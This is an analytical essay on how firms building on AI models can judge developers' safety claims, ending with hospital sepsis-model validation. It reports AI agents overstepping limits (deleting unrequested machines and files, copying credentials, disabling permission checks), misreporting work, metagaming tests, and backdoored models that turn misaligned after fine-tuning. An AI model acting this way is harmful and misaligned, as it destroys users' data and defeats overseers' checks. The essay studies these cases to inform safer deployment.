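# How firms that build on AI models should treat developers' safety assurances they cannot check

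## What deployers rely on and why they cannot check it

Large AI models are computer programs that write text and software, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by more than a hundred experts, reports that developing one of the most capable models costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The few companies that can afford this, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, mostly keep their best models on servers and sell access to them. Many more firms, including hospitals, banks and software companies, build products and internal tools on models they did not train. A company that trains a model and sells access to it is a *developer*, and a firm that uses or builds on someone else's model is a *deployer*.

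Most of the evidence available to a deployer on whether a model is safe enough for its purpose comes from the developer. A *safety assurance* is any statement by a developer, or by someone it engages, that a model is safe enough in some respect, with or without published evidence. The deployer can seldom repeat the tests behind such a statement, but it still has to decide how much weight to give the statement and what to do if it deserves little.

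Suppose a payroll company gives a coding agent write access to its systems. A coding agent is a model set up to work through a programming task in many steps, reading and editing files and running commands. Write access lets it change or delete data as well as read it. The company wants to know whether the agent will keep to the task, whether it will ever delete records nobody asked it to touch, and whether an outsider could steer it with text planted in a file. If the company is wrong about any of these, several thousand people might not get their wages.

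### From the developer to the customer

The payroll company gets its model through a subscription to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from the Microsoft subsidiary GitHub, which offers a menu of models. If the company picks one of Anthropic's Claude models, its requests go to computers run by Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud or Anthropic itself, according to GitHub's documentation. The company cannot tell from that list which of the three will answer. GitHub adds instructions and tools, and passes every request and answer through its own filters for harmful or offensive content. The payroll company decides what the agent is allowed to access. "Upstream" in such a chain means towards the model's developer, here Anthropic. The employers whose payrolls the company runs are at the other end, and may not know the chain exists.

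*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) centres its account of AI supply chains on the point that each party generally sees and controls only its own part. It describes a hypothetical workplace support chatbot. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed, a database adds their recent messages about deadlines, a third-party classifier labels the combined text a mental health crisis, and the exchange ends in a formal report. This can happen without any component malfunctioning. The payroll company could have the same problem if the model reliably requests confirmation before deleting anything but the product around it automatically approves every request.

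Deployers and developers can both lack the information they need to assess risks. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) notes that firms that modify other companies' models may be unable to find or reduce the resulting risks without enough information about the underlying model. It also says upstream developers are unlikely to predict the risks of every modification. Even a candid developer could not vouch for the payroll company's particular arrangement of permissions, prompts and databases.

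The company needs to know about the *served model*, the combination of model version, hidden instructions, filters, routing and settings that answers its requests. This can differ a good deal from the model the company selected by name. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a test of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. In one set of coding scenarios, a filter against cyber misuse diverted so many requests that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, produced 95% of the valid responses. All the successful attacks were against the older model. The reported success rate of about 9% therefore mostly reflects how Opus 4.8 performed, which readers know only because Anthropic chose to explain it.

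The same model can also have different filters or retirement dates depending on the host. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) compares what nine developers and seven hosting services disclose about changes to their models. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service lacks. Amazon continued to list Claude 3 Haiku as available for 143 days after Anthropic had retired it from its own service. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used one model name for a succession of different systems over nineteen months.

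### What a developer's assurance consists of

The main document is the *system card*, which a developer publishes with a model to report its evaluations and safeguards. The one for Fable 5.1 runs to more than two hundred pages. Some developers also publish risk reports, which make a broader case about how much serious harm their models could do and why the developer thinks the risk is acceptable. These reports often have passages blacked out. A usage policy sets out what customers may not do with the model, so it covers the payroll company's own duties but contains very little about how the agent behaves.

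Deployers also rely on contracts and certificates, many of which concern data. On its hosting page, GitHub relays promises from OpenAI, Amazon and Google not to train models on customers' data. GitHub reports in *Copilot data residency in US + EU and FedRAMP compliance now available* (2026) that, for US government customers, all model hosts and infrastructure also meet the Moderate standard of FedRAMP, the federal scheme for authorising cloud services. This is useful information about the servers, but it doesn't show whether an agent will drop the wrong database table. GitHub does address behaviour on the hosting page, where it warns that Kimi K2.7 Code, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, may be less aligned than the other models and that customers should conduct their own evaluations before enabling it.

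An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, reported as a score, a rate or a finding. It needs a set of tasks, a particular version of the model with particular settings and tools, and a grader (a person, a program or another model) with a rule for what counts as success. Changing any of these can change the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation in this sense from verification, which means confirming that a specific claim is true. A system card gives the payroll company plenty of evaluation results but no verification. The paper proposes audits, graded by how much the auditor has to take on trust, to provide that verification.

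A developer that reports its model refused 94% of harmful prompts must also judge whether that result makes the model safe enough to release. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that developers disclose least about judgements of this kind, although far more depends on them than on the reported results. (NeurIPS is a leading machine learning conference.) A deployer that could reproduce every score would still need the developer's reasons for treating those scores as good enough.

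### Why the deployer cannot repeat the tests

The most common obstacle is missing material. To check the 94% figure, an outsider would need the prompts, the instructions to the graders, the scoring rule and the exact model version. Vishwarupe and colleagues find that developers typically withhold the prompt set, the graders' instructions and the reasons for the threshold. When a developer reports instead that an outside team attacked the model and found nothing alarming, it almost never publishes the team's protocol. Withholding some of this material protects the test, because a model trained on published questions can score well just from having seen them.

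Outsiders also do not get the same model as the developer. Anthropic runs some tests on a "helpful-only" version, trained with little or no instruction to refuse harmful requests, to see what the model could do if its safeguards failed. It sells the finished model in two forms and has kept this arrangement in its latest release. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one underlying model, available as Fable to everyone, with strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and as Mythos to organisations that apply and pass vetting. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations for the 5.1 models in-house. Some outside testers received versions without the training to refuse, but Anthropic now requires external evaluations to run with its blocking filters switched on.

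The mismatch can also go the other way, with the vendor testing something better than customers receive. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a language model that runs on the user's own device, describes published figures for a private add-on tuned to a specific task. Other software makers can ship only the underlying general model, so the figures do not apply to what they ship. The audit finds no misconduct, and the private configuration may well perform as reported.

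Even if the payroll company obtained the test material, it could not show that it was testing the same system the developer tested. Of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, seven publish quantitative safety results. Only Anthropic identifies the model it tested as a fixed version that customers can call, and it does not do so for every reported number. None offers a way to confirm that the system now answering requests is the one in the document. One hosting service, Replicate, labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents, which shows that such confirmation is possible, at least where the host controls the files. One rater did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence. The study covers only public information, and a very large customer may get more under contract.

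Contracts can also obstruct testing. Abraham and Bucknall classify six of the nine developers as restricting benchmarking. Cohere, a Canadian developer, forbids use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five have broader clauses against building competing products, which a lawyer could stretch to cover benchmarking. A payroll company privately testing a tool for its own use probably has little to fear from those five. The clauses are a greater risk for researchers who would publish comparisons, and if the clauses deter them, the payroll company loses access to their results.

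Lack of expertise is another obstacle to checking. For the prompt injection test described above, the security firm Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models and gave it 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 attempts for each configuration. Few payroll companies employ anyone who could build such an attacker or judge whether the scenarios resemble their own systems. Brundage and colleagues expect shared independent audits to help such firms most, because each would otherwise have to attempt the same assessment alone.

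Some of the secrecy is justified. A full account of how a developer tests for help with biological weapons could help someone build one, and a published list of working attacks would help attackers. Vishwarupe and colleagues sensibly propose that developers publish what they safely can and show the rest to reviewers in confidence. If even confidential review is impossible, the claim may be included as context but should not be used to support a conclusion such as "the safeguards are adequate". They wrote the rule for scientific papers, but it suits buyers equally well. The payroll company can accept that Anthropic has good reasons to withhold some information without relying on that information as if it had seen it.

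### Three kinds of claim

These obstacles do not affect all assurances equally. It helps to sort claims by what it would take to check them.

Some assurances are *testable through ordinary access*. The payroll company can copy its systems, fill the copy with invented employees, give the agent a few hundred typical tasks and count how often it edits something outside the task. The company needs no help from Anthropic, and the result describes the served model in the company's own setting, which no system card does. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) accept in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that tests of outward behaviour are enough to show that a capability is present or to put bounds on bias and robustness.

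Such tests need many runs to detect rare behaviour. If an agent misbehaves with probability *p* on each run, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so after a thousand clean runs a firm can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. Lowering that limit to 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean runs. If the agent read 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) in each run, the input alone would cost about $24,000 at the list price of Fable 5.2. A large bank could easily pay that, but preparing realistic tasks and grading the results would probably cost much more.

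Checking other claims *needs inside access* to the developer's logs, its training process, the model's internal workings, or the versions it does not sell. For example, Anthropic monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases of the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very rare cases of it launching helper agents with the checks disabled. Together these made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. This may be the most relevant finding in the card for a firm about to give the model write access, but the firm has almost no chance of reproducing it. An outside assessor, meaning an organisation other than the developer that tests a model or reviews claims about it, could check the finding if Anthropic opened its records.

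Nobody, including the developer, can yet verify the remaining claims. The clearest example is the claim that a model has no rare catastrophic tendency. The arithmetic above holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish between the two. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a model that has a tendency but does not show it during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it, so no number of clean results can distinguish them. Bengio and colleagues conclude that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

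Research on models' internals may change which safety claims can be checked. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which simple detectors applied to a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of strategically deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. These results are impressive, but they came from constructed scenarios, and if only one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, the same detector would raise about a hundred false alarms for each deceptive answer it caught. Further progress would let people with inside access check claims that no one can verify now, but the payroll company does not have that access.

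One sentence of sales material can contain all three claims. "Safe for enterprise coding" may mean that the agent usually keeps to its task, that it rarely evades permission checks across millions of uses, and that it has no hidden disposition to do serious damage. A deployer has to separate these claims before deciding which to believe.

### Two ways of relying on someone else's grade

The payroll company cannot check everything, so it will rely on others for some things. *Mechanical reliance* means letting another party's grade settle a decision automatically. For example, a purchasing rule might grant write access to any model whose developer rates its risk as "low". *Informed reliance* means using the grade after checking how its author arrives at it, and keeping a way to challenge or override it. The company might read how Anthropic tested for prompt injection, notice that an older model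 gave most of the answers, run its own trial on invented records, and withhold delete permission.

The distinction comes from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. Its *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (2010), where CRA stands for credit rating agency, said that firms could use ratings as one input, but that investment managers should understand the basis of the agency's opinion and that using a rating did not lessen a firm's own responsibility. Small banks were expected to assess only the holdings that could materially affect them, in proportion to the complexity and size of those holdings.

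Investors who rely on credit ratings have faced much the same problem as firms that rely on AI developers' assurances. A *rating* is an agency's opinion, given as a letter grade, of how likely a borrower is to repay a *bond*, which is a tradable loan to a company or government. Agencies often had information that investors lacked, and from the 1970s the borrowers paid them for the ratings. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the FSB's *Reducing Reliance on Credit Ratings* named overreliance on ratings, at the expense of firms' own analysis, as a key problem, which the agencies' incentives made worse. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) treats the agencies' failure as a warning for private oversight of AI. AI assurances are in one respect weaker than ratings, because they come from the developer itself, whereas a rating comes from someone other than the borrower. Investors can also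 check ratings against later *defaults*, or failures to pay as promised, while Bengio and colleagues find that sparse incident reporting makes it hard to tell how well AI developers' safety practices work.

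## The GPT-5.6 system card and the files its users lost

GPT-5.6 is a family of three OpenAI models: Sol, the flagship at the time; Terra, a cheaper model; and Luna, the cheapest. OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June 2026, announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), and published a detailed safety document, the full *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), on 9 July. By 15 July, three users had reported that Sol had deleted their files or emptied a live database. The card contains a test of closely related behaviour and a warning about it, which raises the question of what the payroll company could have learned from reading the card before giving a coding agent write access.

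### The test for destructive actions

One of OpenAI's evaluations measures whether a model can finish a programming task without overwriting the user's work. OpenAI plants user changes and data in the model's workspace where the task puts them at risk, and reports two scores. The "avoidance" score measures only whether the model leaves this material alone, while the combined score also requires a correct solution to the task.

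| Model | Avoidance | Avoidance and correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

OpenAI describes Sol as still strong and slightly below GPT-5.5 on avoidance. If the scores are shares of runs, Sol overwrote something in 17% of them and GPT-5.5 in 12%, so destructive failures rose by about two fifths. The tie at 0.44 doesn't show that Sol is as safe, because the combined score counts a run that only leaves the task unsolved and a run that destroys the user's data as equal failures. Subtracting the combined score from the avoidance score suggests that Sol had fewer harmless failures than GPT-5.5 (39% against 44%), which offset its additional destructive ones. At the payroll company, overwritten records might leave people unpaid, whereas an unsolved task might waste an hour.

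The comparison with GPT-5.5 is also less direct than it looks. OpenAI tested and deployed its earlier models with extra instructions to be careful, but trained GPT-5.6 to be careful without them. GPT-5.5 therefore probably scored 0.88 with those instructions. The drop could come from removing them, from a change in the model, or from both, and only scores for each model with and without the instructions would show which. OpenAI also takes its figures for older models from recent versions of them, which may score differently from the versions it tested at launch. It gives neither the number of runs nor a margin of error for this test. A five-point gap could easily be chance with 100 runs per model, but that would be unlikely with 1,000.

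The payroll company can't use these scores to estimate how often its own system would overwrite or delete data. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks hard, so ordinary work would probably produce overwrites in far fewer than 17% of runs. But the test covers edits in a coding workspace, and the scores don't show how often Sol would empty a database table or delete files outside the project. They are more useful for choosing between the three models. A company that switched from Sol to Luna to save money would get a model that overwrote data in 27% of test runs.

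OpenAI does not say what avoidance score would have been too low for release. Developers' reports often draw this complaint. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported tests of dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on most of the biology tests, yet OpenAI placed it below its threshold for high risk without explaining what result would have changed that classification. Scores also depended heavily on how a company ran the test. DeepMind's result on one AI research task rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

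Those reports concerned models from 2025, and OpenAI has since fixed part of the problem. For GPT-5.6, it compares results on four biology tests with thresholds drawn from experts' performance, finds that three of the thresholds are exceeded, and treats the models as high-risk. The criticism still applies to destructive actions, the behaviour that matters to the payroll company, because OpenAI publishes no threshold for them. It also forecasts that disallowed sexual content will rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and writes that the model "meets our safety bar" without defining that bar.

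### Actions nobody asked for

OpenAI's study of its own employees' coding sessions contains the more direct warning. The company grades the severity of misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI attributes this to Sol's eagerness to finish the task and its tendency to treat anything the user has not clearly forbidden as allowed.

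In one session, a user authorised Sol to delete three named remote virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work might be gone. In another session, a user asked Sol to keep a job running. When the job could not read its cloud files, Sol searched hidden folders for login credentials, copied them to another machine and restarted the job. Sol also edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not.

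OpenAI says the absolute rates of such behaviour remain low. Whether they are low enough depends on how often a company runs the agent and what the agent can reach. If, for illustration, one session in 10,000 contained such an action, a company running 200 sessions a day would expect one every 50 days. That action could be disastrous on the live payroll database but would be only a nuisance on a disposable copy.

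OpenAI advises users to supervise the model when it works as a coding agent, especially in long sessions. It also cautions that the study is better evidence about its own use of the model than about customers'. Its employees often run Sol at the highest reasoning settings, which OpenAI suspects make the model more persistent. The payroll company might therefore see less of this behaviour than OpenAI did, but it might see more if its agent has broader permissions and less attentive users.

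The card also covers what OpenAI calls *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. OpenAI used another model to check Sol's written reasoning on a set of alignment-related tests and found more metagaming than in GPT-5.5, particularly when the tests included impossible coding tasks. A model that metagames might behave better when it recognises a test, or carelessly when it mistakes a real system for a toy one. OpenAI suggests treating a test with a lot of metagaming like one whose questions the model saw in training. Checking written reasoning can only catch metagaming that Sol writes down. Sol is also slightly better than GPT-5.5 at shaping that reasoning on request, succeeding in 1.3% of cases where the reasoning ran to about 5,000 tokens, against 0.4% for GPT-5.5.

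### Forecasting behaviour by replaying past traffic

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes one way OpenAI makes tests more realistic, which is to use real conversations. Researchers sample conversations that users had with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for a fixed list of misbehaviours. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. Once the model is released, the researchers run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

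The error is the larger rate divided by the smaller, so an error of 2× means the forecast was either double or half the true rate. Across 60 forecasts, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour in three releases, most errors fell within 2–5×. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, an error of 21×.

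Replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Among kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual tests with deliberately difficult prompts were right in 7. Compared with simply guessing that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, replay was closer in only 11 of 20 categories and no better on average, mostly because many rates had barely changed. Replay also largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests. A detector labelled about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the runs from every conventional test.

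The GPT-5.6 card gives much smaller errors, with a median of 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT. These figures measure how faithfully OpenAI's replay reproduces the service, not how accurate the forecasts for Sol are. OpenAI used GPT-5.5 to replay that model's own past conversations, then compared the result with what GPT-5.5 had originally done. It could not fairly check the forecasts in its previous card because it had since changed the method.

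ChatGPT traffic is also a poor guide to what the payroll company would see. Williams and colleagues used conversations from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), file attachments and all traffic from the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls a model. These exclusions cover most of the ways a company would use the model in its business. The results in the card suggest that the choice of traffic matters. OpenAI forecast from the ChatGPT replay that Sol would be about 30% less likely than GPT-5.5 to misrepresent whether it had completed its work. But in its employees' coding sessions, OpenAI found more severe misbehaviour than before, including a false claim of completed work.

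Coding sessions are harder to replay because each step depends on files and services that may have changed since. OpenAI has a model simulate the tools' responses, using a copy of the code as it stood at the time and records of similar calls. The simulated sessions are hard to tell from real ones. When OpenAI asked Sol to pick the real session out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Replays are still likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

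The payroll company may be able to forecast behaviour in its own system better than OpenAI can, because it has its own agent's logs and forecasts improve when the replayed conversations more closely resemble future use. Williams and colleagues got an average error of 1.75× with recent private traffic, compared with 2.44× with WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations. The company could replay each of last month's sessions up to the point just before a consequential step, ask the new model for its next command, and read the command without running it.

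### What users lost and how OpenAI answered

Ticong (2026) collected the three accounts in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. Joey Kudish, a programmer, said Sol finished his task correctly and then began a cleanup he had not requested. A helper agent received a wrong or incomplete file path and started deleting his home directory, but he had backups and recovered. Bruno Lemos, another programmer, said Sol damaged a live production database. His screenshot showed the model reporting that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", which cleared the tables. Matt Shumer, a technology investor, lost almost all the files on his Mac to a command that deletes permanently. He acknowledged giving the agent full access to his computer.

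OpenAI answered on 16 July through Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), he said that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" of deleted files. The deletions happened most often when users had turned on full access without a sandbox (a closed-off environment that limits what the agent can touch) or auto-review (which checks for risky actions and blocks them). The model would try to change $HOME, the setting that holds the location of the user's personal files, to point to a temporary folder. It would then delete $HOME by mistake, along with the user's files.

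This is a confirmed cause of some of the losses, but Sottiaux did not link it to any named user, and it fits some of their accounts better than others. It fits Shumer's, since he had full access on and lost his personal files. Kudish's wrong path may or may not be the same error. A mistake about $HOME does not explain how Lemos lost database tables to a test run, and the evidence for what happened there is the model's own account in a screenshot. Some reports also overstated the finding. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* changed "most commonly" in Sottiaux's statement to "almost always". The incident database of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has an entry titled *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, but its summary is AI-generated from press reports and adds no independent evidence.

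The problem may be older than GPT-5.6. In a forum post from March, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a user reported that GPT-5.4 had deleted files well outside the project folder, also with full access turned on. Nobody has confirmed this report. If it is right, going back to an earlier model would have protected users less than changing the permissions.

Techzine reports that OpenAI promised a fuller analysis, further safeguards, and guidance towards safer permission settings. It was also updating the developer message, the standing instructions that accompany a request. The update resembles the extra prompting that OpenAI had removed from its destructive-actions test a few weeks earlier. Nobody has published a test of whether removing the instructions caused the losses.

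A few losses among a very large number of sessions do not show that the card was wrong, since they would be consistent with OpenAI's statement that rates were low. A careful reader could not have predicted the $HOME mistake from the card, but would have known that Sol sometimes deleted things the user had not named, that it tended to take silence for permission, and that OpenAI wanted people to supervise it. That was enough to justify keeping the sandbox and auto-review on, working on a copy of the database, storing backups where the agent could not reach them, and requiring a person to approve deletions. These measures limit the damage whatever the true rate is, so the payroll company could have adopted them without deciding how much to trust the word "low". They also protect the company better than supervision alone, since a deletion command can finish before anyone has read it.

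### Whether the tested model is the one that answers

On 6 August OpenAI gave ChatGPT users new versions of Sol and Luna under the same names, while Codex and ChatGPT Work stayed on the July versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) distinguishes the versions by month. If the payroll company's staff had tried Sol in ChatGPT that August, liked its behaviour and then turned it on in Codex, they would have deployed a different model from the one they tried.

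The August document covers less than the July card. It has no destructive-actions test and no study of unrequested actions, which matters little as long as coding users stay on the July version. OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because most ChatGPT use happens there, and the capability tests at the highest. The cybersecurity results come from near-final versions of the models, and OpenAI did not repeat its tests of AI self-improvement. OpenAI discloses all this and gives sensible reasons, for example that it added no new cybersecurity training between the tested and released versions. A deployer still has to check which month, version and reasoning setting any score for "GPT-5.6 Sol" comes from. It should also note the date it read a card, since OpenAI added material on prompt injection to the July card on 3 August.

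A second audit supports Abraham and Bucknall's finding that public documents do not link a developer's tests to the model customers use. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, covers seven developers and six hosting services. None of the 13 provides all three of these: a fixed version that the developer evaluated, a version label that customers can see when they call the model, and an account of which changes lead to new tests or narrow the earlier claims. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model. Its card reports results for "gpt-5-thinking", while customers can call a version with the date 7 August 2025 in its name, and the card does not specify whether the two are the same.

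The ICML paper also reports four small experiments, or probes, on running systems:

- Some responses steer a risky request towards something harmless without refusing it. A test that counts only refusals could misread them.
- DeepSeek V3 behaved differently depending on which service's endpoint (the address that software calls) answered.
- A single deployment behaved differently depending on the language of the request.
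- Answers changed over 30 days of repeated questions, at settings meant to remove random variation.

The probes are illustrations. An outsider cannot tell from them how common such differences are, or whether the model, a filter, a hidden instruction or the routing causes them. The result on language could occur without any change in the system. It suggests that a company whose employees write to the agent in Polish should be wary of safety tests run in English.

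Abraham and Bucknall call a change a *silent update* if it materially affects behaviour and the developer has not publicly tied it to a version and a date. Replacing a safety filter can be a silent update even if the model stays the same. The August release of Sol was not a silent update, because OpenAI announced it and published new tests. Eight of the nine developers in their sample keep a public log of changes, but these logs cover launches and prices far better than behaviour, and only two developers flag changes relevant to safety. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of fairness audits whose subjects include Sol, concludes that audit evidence can expire without the auditor being able to tell when, because the provider controls both the model and the information about it.

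Some evidence suggests that unannounced replacement of models is uncommon. *KBF* (2026) identifies each model by a fingerprint, based on its answers to questions at the edge of its knowledge. All 16 models in the study remained stable for seven weeks. In a longer follow-up of 11 endpoints, which ran to September 2026, some no longer matched their fingerprints, though the study tested each endpoint only once. The method might also miss a new filter or hidden instruction that changes a model's behavior but not its knowledge. It therefore seems reasonable to assume by default that a model will stay the same for a few weeks, but less reasonable to assume this of the filters, instructions and anything else around it.

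The payroll company can reduce the problem by requesting a model by its dated version name where the provider offers one. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) finds that dated names consistently returned the same version label, while undated names can switch to a new version. It recommends logging the label returned with every response. It also reports four cases in which a provider's documentation contradicted how the service behaved, including a limit on output length that one model exceeded 39-fold. The label is only the provider's claim about which version ran, so the log will show announced changes but may miss silent ones.

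To catch the rest, the company has to test for changes in behaviour. *RADE* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of requests, running it on each new version and counting how often the outcome changes:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *x* is a request and *g*ₜ(*x*) is the type of outcome that version *t* produces, such as answering, declining, asking a person or carrying out an action. Suppose the company keeps 500 requests. The old version deletes records in five of them and the new version deletes records in five others. The deletion rate is 1% both times, but *D* is at least 2%, and the company knows which ten requests to inspect. Some changes may be improvements, so a high *D* is a reason to inspect them but doesn't show that the new version is worse. *D* also misses cases where a wrong answer replaces a right one, because both count as answering. Since models vary from run to run,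 the company should first compare two runs of the old version to see how much change is noise.

### Changes the deployer makes itself

A deployer's own choices can also invalidate a developer's test results. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI observed that overreach became more pronounced when the model's instructions emphasised persistence. If the payroll company tells its agent never to stop until the monthly run is complete, it makes overreach more likely. Influential benchmarks could miss this because they score a model's outputs for fixed inputs, as Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) note in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*.

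Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on one's own examples, changes the model itself. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) presents a proof that questioning a model from outside cannot show whether it will stay safe after further training or whether a single harmless training step would release hidden bad behaviour. The researchers also built models that passed all the standard tests for privacy, resistance to misuse and honesty, then became severely misaligned after one harmless update. Because they designed the models to do this, the experiment shows that such models can exist but does not estimate how often ordinary fine-tuning has this effect on a commercial model. It is still a good reason to treat a fine-tuned model as untested and to repeat the safety tests, even when the training data look harmless.

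The deployer's own safeguards can fail when the underlying model changes. Some safety filters work on embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text, and depend on these staying the same from version to version. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues artificially shifted the embeddings by about one degree. The filter's score for telling safe from unsafe text fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than chance. Its average confidence fell by only 14%, and it made 72% of its mistakes with high confidence. Real updates may shift embeddings by more or less. A company that uses such a filter would need to recheck it against examples with known answers after every update, because the filter's confidence would give little warning that it had stopped working.

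## Hospitals that bought AI on the vendor's figures

A hospital that buys a tool to predict illness can later compare the predictions with what happened to its patients. This makes some vendors' claims much easier to check than the claims in a system card, yet many hospitals have installed such tools without checking. Epic Systems gave customers accuracy figures for a sepsis model, but researchers found the model much less accurate when they tested it on ten months of one hospital's records. Pieces Technologies advertised an error rate so low that a customer would have needed hundreds of thousands of cases to confirm it.

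### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. Prompt antibiotics and fluids reduce deaths, so hospitals want to spot it early. Epic sells the electronic health record software that about half of US hospitals use, and in 2018 it released a sepsis prediction model that runs within that software. The model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

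Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers, mostly at the University of Michigan, published a test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They checked its scores against the records of 38,455 hospital stays by adults admitted to the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUC was 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, it raised alerts in 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

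The AUC doesn't tell a nurse how often an alert is right. That depends on three other numbers:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of sepsis cases that the model flags. At Michigan this was 843 of 2,552, or 33%.
- *Specificity* is the share of other stays in which it stays silent, here 83%.
- *Prevalence* is the share of all stays with sepsis, here 6.6%.

The share of alerts that are correct is then

(sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

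which comes to about 12%. In 1,000 stays there would be 66 cases of sepsis. The model would flag 22 of them, along with about 159 patients who did not have sepsis. If only 2.2% of a hospital's patients had sepsis and the model performed equally well, just 4% of alerts would be correct. A vendor cannot give one figure for this that holds for every customer, because it depends on the customer's patients.

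Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that the model is meant to catch patients whom clinicians would otherwise miss. Epic also objected that the researchers had not tuned the model, as a hospital should before using it. The researchers had counted such patients, and found that the model flagged 183 people with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert. These people made up 7% of all sepsis cases. Healthcare IT News misreports this as 7% of the patients clinicians missed, which makes the model look somewhat worse at its intended job than it was. Whether catching one such patient is worth alerts on 37 other stays depends on how much time each alert takes and whether staff start to ignore them.

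Much of the gap between the two AUCs may come from how each side defined sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers, who said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the score could rise for patients whose treatment had begun. This would improve the model's measured accuracy without warning doctors any earlier.

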